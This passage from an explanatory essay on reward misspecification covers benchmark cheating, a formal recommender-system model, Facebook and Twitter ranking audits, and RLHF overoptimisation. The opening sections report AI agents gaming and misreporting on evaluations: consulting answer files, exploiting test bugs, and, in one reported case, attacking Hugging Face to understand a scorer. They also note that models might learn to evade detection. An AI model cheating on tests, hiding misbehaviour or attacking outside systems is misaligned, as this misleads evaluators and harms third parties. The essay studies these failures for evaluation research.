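In their own benchmark, Roth and colleagues left reference answers within the agent's reach and recorded whether it consulted them. GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 34.5% of tasks when the prompt had no instruction about this, on 15.9% when it included a general request to avoid unintended solutions, and on none when it ruled out using files containing solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general request. Roth and colleagues point out that the general request is the realistic case,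 because a designer, like Alice with the lava, can forbid a particular shortcut only after thinking of it.

### One model with three time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

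In June 2026, METR (2026) published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task disallows. The estimate depends on what one does with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
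|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three figures describe the same model on the same tasks. A cheating run doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't, and counting it as a success assumes that it could, so the true figure is presumably in between. That range is wide, with the top at least 24 times the bottom. Discarding the runs avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

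For a model that rarely cheats, the three treatments would give nearly the same answer and the tests could do the measuring by themselves. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depends more on a decision about what should count as success than on the tests. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.)

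METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, their main motive seems to have been to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

### Correct solutions that fail

A fixed test can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 repairs to open-source software. The model is given the code and a description of the problem, and its repair must pass hidden tests. Some check that the repair fixes the problem, and others check that the rest of the software still works. When OpenAI put the set together in 2024, three experts reviewed each candidate problem to exclude unfair tests.

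OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. At least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct repair needn't share, such as a function name missing from the description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

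The audit covered the hard problems, so the share of flawed problems in the whole set is lower. But 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is 82, or 16.4% of the full 500. If we assume for simplicity that no model can pass those 82 honestly, they make up about a fifth of the 400 failures of a model that solves 20% of the set. They make up about 65% of failures at 74.9%, the best score six months before the audit, and about 86% at 80.9%, the best score when OpenAI published it. The tests were just as unfair to weaker models, but they did little harm then because most failures had other causes.

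On the same assumption, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. A model could score higher only if it had information about what the tests require, and OpenAI found signs of this. For some problems, every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description, which means those problems were in the model's training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. By comparison, the whole gain from 74.9% to 80.9% amounts to 30 problems.

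Near its ceiling, a test like this can still separate weak models from strong ones, and a sharp drop in the score would still indicate a problem, but it can't rank the leading models. With 500 problems and a score around 80%, chance alone gives a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, and prior exposure to the answers may add more error than that. New tests can separate the models again. In SpecBench, both strong and weak models scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but the weak ones did much worse on the hidden tests.

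OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and found serious flaws there too, in about 30% of the 731 public tasks.

### Whether these are only bugs

Most of these failures could be seen as fixable bugs, such as an answer left where the agent could find it or a test that was too strict. There is good evidence for this view. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests from the models reduced successful cheating almost to zero, although it also lowered their scores on the original, solvable tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes word-game experiments with a planted shortcut at six levels of difficulty. Cheating fell steadily as the shortcut became harder to find, and two of the five models always cheated at the easiest level but never at any other.

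The reply doesn't cover the traffic agent, whose proxy measured average speed correctly. It also has to explain why the same bugs do so much more harm with some models than with others. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used language models as judges to review 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They recorded a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had deliberately exploited a weakness to get credit. To compare models from one company, they used only tasks that all the models in the comparison had passed. On SWE-bench Pro they found:

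| Model | Tasks compared | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Fable 5 committed violations on 25 tasks where the older Opus 4.7 did not, and the reverse was true of one task. GPT-5.6 Sol committed violations on 70 tasks where the older GPT-5.1 did not, and the reverse was again true of one. The weaknesses were presumably in those tasks all along, and a check using only the older models would have missed most of them.

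The latest models reverse the trend. Fable 5.1's rate is lower partly because a model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, which removes the task from the comparison. This explains only about 7 points of the drop, since Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the drop to better alignment, because the agents' access to outside information varied between the recorded runs. METR had also warned in its June post that if future models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers mathematics, office work and visual tasks as well as coding, concludes that current frontier models still have a high propensity to cheat. It is therefore hard to say whether the problem is going away, but it clearly doesn't grow steadily with capability.

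Luo and colleagues also repaired three tasks. One early repair blocked the recorded exploit, but when agents tried the task afresh, one attempt in seven reached the same protected information another way. After a further repair, no attempt did. The researchers claim only that the repairs held against the agents they tried, with the number of attempts they allowed.

The engineer is right that people can fix most of these flaws once they know about them. However, every fix is a reward update, and each new model may expose the need for another. This is a reason to maintain the tests rather than write them once, however carefully, and leave them alone. A finite set of tests also can't check every possible input, so some wrong programs will always pass.

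Repairs can also change how capable the models appear. One of the three tasks asks for a working description of an industrial robot, and three models had passed it by looking up an existing description. Once they could no longer do this, each model made three new attempts, and only one of the nine succeeded.

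## A recommender system that optimises two of four things people value

Each repair to a coding test adds something the original left out, but other rewards leave things out permanently because some of what people want is too hard to measure. The standard example is the systems that rank posts and videos on social media. A company can count the clicks on every post, but it can't ask every user how they felt after reading it.

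In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use a mathematical model to work out when optimising only part of what people want leaves them worse off. In the model, what people want and the physical limits stay the same. The world changes only because the agent keeps optimising (an active driver, in the terms of Khetarpal and colleagues), and that is enough to turn a good proxy into a bad one.

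### The model

A state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute that people care about. Their utility $U(s)$ is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises. People can't have unlimited amounts of everything, so only some states are possible:

$$\mathcal{S} = \{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ s_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i \,\}$$

The constraint function $C$ is also continuous and rises with every attribute, and $b_i$ is the floor below which attribute $i$ can't fall. The designer gives the agent a proxy utility $\tilde{U}$ that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$. The agent starts in state $s^{(0)}$ and changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states. It may take any route as long as its proxy score eventually approaches the highest possible value, or grows without limit if there is none.

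In the paper's main example, a recommender system affects four attributes: ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on a screen:

$$U(s) = s_A + s_B + s_C + s_D, \qquad s_A^2 + s_B^2 + s_C^2 + s_D^2 \le 100$$

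Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, so the reward function is $s_A + s_B$.

### A good start and a bad finish

Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the platform starts at (2, 2, 6, 6). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly imagine a chronological or random feed that starts with high diversity and well-being. Suppose also that the system raises revenue and engagement quality by equal amounts, and lowers the other two by equal amounts and no more than it must.

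| Stage | State | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 2, 6, 6) | 4 | 16 |
| No spare room left | (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best possible state | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| Utility back to its starting level | (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| End | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The squares add up to only 80 at the start, so the system can first improve revenue and engagement quality without reducing diversity or well-being. After that, it has to take attention from diversity and well-being, which still raises utility until the platform reaches (5, 5, 5, 5). Beyond that point, utility falls while the proxy score keeps rising. The last step in the table raises the proxy score by 0.14 but lowers utility by 1.86, leaving it 5.9 below the best attainable level.

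Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the reversal with a quantity they call sensitivity:

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i} \left( \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i} \right)^{-1}$$

This sensitivity is roughly how much utility people gain for each unit of the shared budget that goes to attribute $i$. In the example it equals $1/(2s_i)$, so it falls as an attribute grows. At the start, it is 0.25 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.083 for the other two, so shifting a little attention from either of those two to revenue adds three times as much utility as it removes. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 0.1, and the same shift gains nothing. At (7, 7, 1, 1) the sensitivities are 0.07 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.5 for the other two, and the shift removes seven times as much utility as it adds.

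The designers therefore chose the right two attributes for the starting state. Each unit of revenue is worth the same to people, but each one takes more away from everything else than the one before.

The starting point also matters. From (1, 1, 1, 1), which is worth 4, the same proxy would lead to the same final state, worth 14.1. People would be better off than at the start, but still 5.9 short of what they could have had.

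### What the theorems prove

Theorem 1 covers any proxy that omits at least one attribute and rises with all the others. If the agent settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. This is because, if diversity were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly to make room for more revenue. That would increase the proxy score, so the agent would not have settled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome may not be bad, since an attribute's floor could be tolerable.

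Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For each level of utility $u$, consider the set

$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

The condition is that this set is compact for every $u$, which here means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or worth less than $u$. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is, provided that any one of the omitted attributes has a low enough floor.

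To see why, take all the possible states worth at least $u$. Compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, one can lower the omitted attribute a little and raise a proxy attribute, provided that the floor is low enough to allow it. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state worth at least $u$. An agent that keeps raising its score will eventually pass the old maximum, and every state beyond it is worth less than $u$. (If the agent's score keeps returning to high values without settling there, utility keeps returning to values below $u$.)

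The condition is also necessary. Without it, some sequence of possible states goes to infinity while every state in it is worth at least $u$. One can then construct an incomplete proxy and a route for the agent that keeps passing through those states, so optimising that proxy doesn't have to be ruinous.

The loss in the worked example is limited because the floor is 0, but lowering the floor wouldn't increase the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the example as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2, but a sum of squares rises with an attribute only when it is above 0. Pushing diversity down to −3 would use 9 units of the budget instead of freeing any, so the system would still stop at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0).

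The loss can grow without limit only if lowering an omitted attribute keeps freeing resources, however low it already is. Suppose an attribute at level $s$ uses $s + s^2$ of the budget when it is above 0 and $s$ when it is below. With a floor of 0, the system ends at about (6.6, 6.6, 0, 0), worth 13.2. With a floor of −100, it ends at about (11.8, 11.8, −100, −100), worth −176. With a floor of −1,000, the outcome is worth about −1,936.

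Few real attributes are likely to fall without limit. Diversity reaches its minimum when everyone sees the same post, and a company that makes its users miserable will presumably stop earning more from them at some point. The claim of unlimited loss is therefore hard to apply to an actual platform. The turning point in the example requires only that attributes compete for something scarce and that increasing any one of them brings diminishing returns.

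The theorems cover only proxies that omit an attribute. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) credits this criticism to Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* and extends the model to proxies that include every attribute but trade them off wrongly. If the possible states are bounded, some proxy of this kind drives utility down to a level $\eta$ or below if and only if utility is $\eta$ or less in some state where no attribute can rise without another falling.

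In the recommender example the lowest such value is 10, at (10, 0, 0, 0). A less extreme proxy could give revenue ten times the weight of each of the other three attributes. Optimising it would lead to about (9.85, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99), worth 12.8, which is worse than leaving out diversity and well-being altogether. However, Cross and colleagues prove only that harmful proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

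### Revising the proxy as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the designer intervene at regular intervals of length $\delta$. Each time, the designer looks at what has happened so far and either keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the agent off.

Reviewing the agent at intervals hardly helps without further assumptions. Proposition 3 shows that the best guaranteed result is a gain of zero, which the designer gets by switching the agent off at once. However short the interval, some agent could do more harm than good before the first review, because it could raise its proxy score by increasing revenue a tiny amount while destroying an enormous amount of diversity.

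They therefore assume an efficient agent, which never chooses a state if another possible state has at least as high a proxy score, changes no attribute by more, and changes at least one by less. It may still sacrifice diversity, but only as far as doing so improves the proxy attributes.

For an efficient agent, Theorem 3 gives a rule for choosing the proxy. The designer selects the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivities at the present state, then uses the true utility function with the other attributes fixed, in the formula, at their present values. Near the present state, any change that raises this proxy also raises true utility because, as in the example, each transfer moves resources from an attribute where they do little good to one where they do more. The sensitivities change with the state, but over a short enough distance they change too little to affect this result.

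Proposition 4 turns this into the condition that the agent must not change the world faster than people can respond. If the state moves at a rate below $\varepsilon$, it can travel at most $\varepsilon\delta$ between reviews. The designer can count on an improvement if everything within that distance lies in the region where Theorem 3 applies.

Suppose the recommender raises the attributes in its proxy by 0.5 a week. It passes the best state after six weeks, and diversity and well-being reach 0 in the eleventh week, before designers who review it once a quarter look at it again.

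If the designers review the proxy every four weeks, the platform is at (4, 4, 5.83, 5.83) at the first review, and utility is 19.7. Revenue still has a higher sensitivity than diversity, so the designers keep the proxy. By the second review, the platform is at (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74), and utility is 19.5. Utility peaked and began to fall between the two reviews, so the interval was too long for the guarantee to hold, but the designers can now reward diversity and well-being instead and recover most of the loss. With weekly reviews, they could stop at (5, 5, 5, 5).

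A faster system would need more frequent reviews, so a schedule that used to be adequate can become too infrequent as an agent becomes more capable. The reviews can end once the platform reaches the best state, because nothing else in the model changes. They would have to continue if the environment also drifted for other reasons.

The rule is hard to apply in practice because, to compare sensitivities, the designers need to know about the attributes they left out as too hard to measure. A company could learn about these by surveying a sample of users every month, even if it can't get a well-being score for each post. But Theorem 3 also assumes that the designers can put any $J$ attributes into the proxy. If they can't include either diversity or well-being, the most they can do at the second review is switch the optimisation off.

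### Holding the other attributes constant

A designer could instead forbid the agent to change any attribute that the proxy omits. If the proxy is again the true utility function with the omitted attributes fixed at their starting values, Proposition 2 shows that every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. In the example, the recommender would raise revenue and engagement quality to 3.74 each, leave the other two attributes at 6, and stop. True utility would be 19.5, nearly the maximum, without any reviews.

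It does this well only because the platform started with spare room. A system that started at (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) would have none and could not improve anything. The agent would also have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has written down. Researchers have tried to approximate this by penalising large changes to the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain difficult. A recommender system can hardly avoid affecting the diversity of what people read.

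Periodic revision has a different weakness. Its guarantee no longer applies when the $J + 1$ most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, which can happen before the system reaches the best state. At (4, 4, 4, 7.21), for example, the first three attributes tie, so Theorem 3 can't be used to choose two of them, but the state has a value of only 19.2.

Proposition 5 combines the two methods and does reach the best state, provided that utility is concave and the constraint convex (roughly, each further gain in an attribute adds less utility and uses more resources). In each period, the proxy contains only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds everything else constant. From (2, 2, 6, 6), the designer might begin with revenue and diversity, which would both move to 5.48. Engagement quality and well-being would both move to 4.47 in the second period. Pairing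 revenue with engagement quality in the third period and diversity with well-being in the fourth would bring all four to 5. However, the guarantee requires a designer who keeps revising the proxy and an agent that can hold everything else constant.

### Incomplete contracts

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. Ideally, a company that hires a contractor would sign a contract that covered every possible event. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why real contracts fall short of this, and why reward functions do too, for many of the same reasons. People can't think of every contingency, working out and writing the terms is expensive, and a court can't enforce a term about something it can't verify. The paper calls misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

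An incomplete contract is sometimes the better choice, since parties who expect to learn more may deliberately leave terms open and plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list planned revision of the reward as the counterpart for AI. The reason for revision is slightly different in the recommender model. The proxy can hold only a few terms, and the most useful terms change as the agent works, so the designers revise it even though they learn nothing new about what people want.

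Economists have studied a problem closer to the recommender's. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that strong rewards for a measurable task can draw effort away from one that is hard to measure. Schools may therefore do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to tie their pay to test scores. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest similar restraint for AI. For example, designers might reward a self-driving car less for speed if its reward for cooperating with other drivers is unreliable.

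This lesson doesn't apply to every reward. A teacher finds effort tiring, so a smaller bonus for test scores leads to less coaching for the test. A recommender in the model has no penalty for effort, so halving its reward for revenue and engagement quality would leave its best policy unchanged. Weakening the reward helps only if the reward also includes a term for the neglected attribute, however crude, or if the designer limits how far the system optimises.

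Human contracts also work because people fill in what the contracts leave out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a worker who both earn a reward for each box they carry across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward has no term for vases, while the worker walks round it because law and custom add an implied term about breakage. A robot that could infer such terms would presumably need fewer reward updates. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't suggest building one community's norms into the robot, because the right behaviour varies. If the boxes contain urgent medical supplies, for example, a broken vase may not matter.

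### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017, Facebook users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before, according to Metz's CNN Business report on internal documents. That December, the company planned a new metric called "meaningful social interactions" for ranking its News Feed, and launched it in early 2018.

In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal memos to follow what happened next. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the aim was to improve well-being, citing research that interacting with other people was better for users than passively watching videos. The company also wanted to stop the decline in engagement. The change was therefore a reward update intended at least partly to include something the old ranking had neglected.

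The new metric awarded 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or message. Multipliers adjusted these points according to how the people knew each other, but the metric did not distinguish kind comments from furious ones.

Facebook got some of the results it had hoped for. The fall in comments slowed, and daily use mostly improved. Time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and users found posts from people close to them more meaningful. But in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares gave angry posts more prominence. One Polish political party estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers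 that they tried to attack their opponents less harshly, but that they used what worked.

This resembles the second half of the recommender example, in which a proxy keeps rising at the expense of what it omits. But much of the damage came from how other people, such as publishers and politicians, responded to the metric, and the model doesn't include them. This case is closer to the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

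The evidence is also weaker than the detail suggests, because it consists mostly of internal memos and complaints, some from publishers who had lost traffic. One research firm found that the share of insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began in 2017, before the new ranking, with the clashes over Catalan separatism. Facebook's spokesman replied that some political divisions had been growing since long before the platform existed.

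Later updates are better documented. In April 2019, a data scientist proposed limiting posts that had spread through long chains of reshares. In the spring of 2020, more than two years after the launch, Facebook reduced the boost that civic and health posts got for the comments and reshares they were likely to attract further down the chain. Early tests had shown that this reduced the spread of false content. Facebook did not announce broader tests on political posts until August 2021. The parties had changed their posts long before, so Facebook fell far short of the speed condition in Proposition 4.

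Facebook also judged proposed updates partly by their effect on MSI, the metric that needed correcting. When staff asked to extend the fix beyond civic and health posts, Zuckerberg was open to testing it. But according to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In the model, the designer chooses each new proxy by its effect on true utility. If a revision has to preserve the old proxy's score, the designer cannot make the correction that the recommender needs after passing (5, 5, 5, 5), because that correction lowers the score.

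### Engagement ranking on Twitter

An audit of Twitter (now X) provides better-controlled evidence. Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all the tweets in a random order. The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the tweets in the chronological feed varied:

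| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Judged by what users said they wanted, it was barely better than showing the latest tweets, and it was worse for political tweets. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that the ranking favoured emotionally charged and toxic tweets. But both comparisons are between two feeds, not between two stages of optimisation, so they can't show whether the ranking once served users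 better, as the model predicts.

Milli and colleagues also tried a different proxy on the same tweets. They ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The new proxy improved some things the old one omitted but worsened another, exposure to opposing views. With only about twenty tweets per user, the researchers couldn't tell whether users would have welcomed civil posts from their opponents.

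Replies may be one reason engagement is a poor proxy. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users professed with the values in their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the ranking amplified correlated slightly negatively with theirs, at −0.15. Users mostly liked and reposted what agreed with their values. They replied much less selectively, and X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, much as Facebook's metric favoured comments.

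In a replication, the mismatch held for Democrats but not for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues caution that nobody has yet tested the role of replies experimentally.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a trial of five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, and reports that they reduced polarisation without reducing engagement. If so, the platforms' usual rankings were causing some polarisation that wasn't needed for engagement, and a company may be able to update its ranking without giving up much. But it also means that the usual rankings weren't efficient in the sense that Theorem 3 requires, so the formal guarantee for updates doesn't cover them.

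An update may also fail to undo the old ranking's effects. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned active X users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made political opinions more conservative, but switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, partly because the algorithmic feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. Neither switch affected how much users disliked the other side. In the model, a designer who notices the problem late can steer the platform back to (5, 5, 5, 5), but on a real platform some changes may outlast the reward that caused them, especially if the feed has altered what users want.

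## Reward models and rubrics that age during language model training

A language model in training can make its own reward unreliable, because training changes what it writes. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers usually learn the reward from human judgements. They have a model write two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After collecting thousands of these comparisons, the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. If $R(x,y)$ is its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) is that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_0$ with probability

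$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(R(x,y_0) - R(x,y_1)\right)}$$

An answer that scores 1 point higher should win 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher should win 88% of the time.

The developers then train the language model, now called the policy, to write answers that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model learned from answers the policy wrote before this training, but it now has to score different ones. Suppose the original answers were mostly too short, so people nearly always preferred the longer of two. The reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then write answers longer than any that people compared.

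According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the score from a fixed reward model usually keeps rising during training, but the answers improve by human standards only for a while and then often get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It happens even though what people want, and everything else outside the training run, stays the same.

### The shape of the curve

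Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the first careful measurement of the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

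They measured how far a policy had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is to write the answer than the old one was. Their formulas use its square root, $d$. For reinforcement learning, the gold score is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

For best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, it is $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, with different constants. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$.

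Both curves rise, peak and fall. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the whole gain has gone by the time $d$ is about 2.7 times as large. These formulas give the gold score, not its gap from the proxy score. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, although it grew roughly in proportion to $d$. If it grew exactly in proportion, with slope $\alpha_p$, the gap would be

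$$(\alpha_p - \alpha)\,d + \beta\, d \log d$$

For example, let $\alpha = \alpha_p = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$:

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 7.4 (peak) | 55 | 11.1 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| 12 | 144 | 18.0 | 3.1 | 14.9 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 30.1 | 0 | 30.1 |

Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the slopes to the regressional variant of Goodhart's law and the $\beta$ term mostly to the extremal variant, which occurs, for example, when the policy writes at unfamiliar lengths. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$. In the example, reducing $\beta$ to 0.4 would raise the peak from 3.7 to 6.3. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

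More surprisingly, a policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance from its starting point as one with 1.2 billion, and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This differs from the traffic simulation, where larger networks produced worse policies, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. It is also surprising that penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point, a standard precaution, worked no better than stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

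The gold model also oversimplifies the problem because it always applies the same standard, whereas people may choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. The policies were not capable enough to manipulate the reward deliberately, and Gao and colleagues expect that their formulas may fail for systems that are.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

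### Retraining the reward model in rounds

The obvious reward update is to collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and each works as well as the first, the total gold score is

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

In the example, a single round to a distance of 20.1 gains nothing, while four rounds of 5.0 each gain 3.5 per round, or 13.9 in all. Retraining affects only the $\beta$ term, so it doesn't reduce the regressional part. The formula also implies that the best attainable score grows in proportion to the number of rounds. That can't continue forever, and Gao and colleagues expected this relationship to break down at some point.

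Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment for four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the proxy reward models had 70 million, and a gold model with 7 billion again stood in for people. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, a new reward model learned from the labels, and the policy trained on its scores. The researchers varied three things:

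| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | Latest round, a sample from every round, or all rounds together | All rounds together did best |
| Reward for the policy | Latest reward model, or several combined | Little difference, unless the reward models were larger |
| Starting point for the policy | Original policy, latest policy, or a blend of earlier ones | The original policy was the most reliable |

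Retraining helped a good deal. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that distance for every method of combining the comparisons, as long as the policy had restarted from the original. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed with each round. But for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and slight overoptimisation remained after four with every method.

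The starting point mattered because a better reward could not always repair a damaged policy. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. By then its answers had become less varied, which left the new reward model with fewer good alternatives to reinforce. Blending policies led to steady improvement on average, but it didn't rescue the worst runs either. Restarting from the original policy avoids this, at the cost of throwing away whatever the policy had learned. (It also means that the distances don't add up, so the best results here are not a direct test of Gao and colleagues' prediction.)

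These rounds of retraining may never settle down. Wolf and colleagues borrow the concept of a performatively stable model, here a reward model that would stay the same if one optimised a policy against it and retrained it on the policy's answers. Existing theory guarantees that repeated retraining converges quickly to such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the answers. Reinforcement learning can turn a small change in reward into a large change in policy, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

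Old comparisons probably help because they preserve evidence about earlier mistakes. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a similar problem in training a student model to imitate a teacher, where the reward comes from a network that learns to tell their answers apart. If that network trains only on the student's latest answers, it can forget faults the student no longer shows but could easily show again. To prevent this, the paper mixes in comparisons from a pool of earlier answers.

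### Criteria that the training run rewrites

A reward model gives one number with no explanation. A rubric instead lists explicit criteria, and a language model acting as judge checks each answer against them. Rubrics suit tasks that have no simple test of success, unlike the coding tasks above. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, used them to train a model with 8 billion parameters to search for sources and write long reports with citations. Each question $x$ has its own criteria $r_k$ with weights $w_k$, and the judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well report $y$ meets each one. The score is

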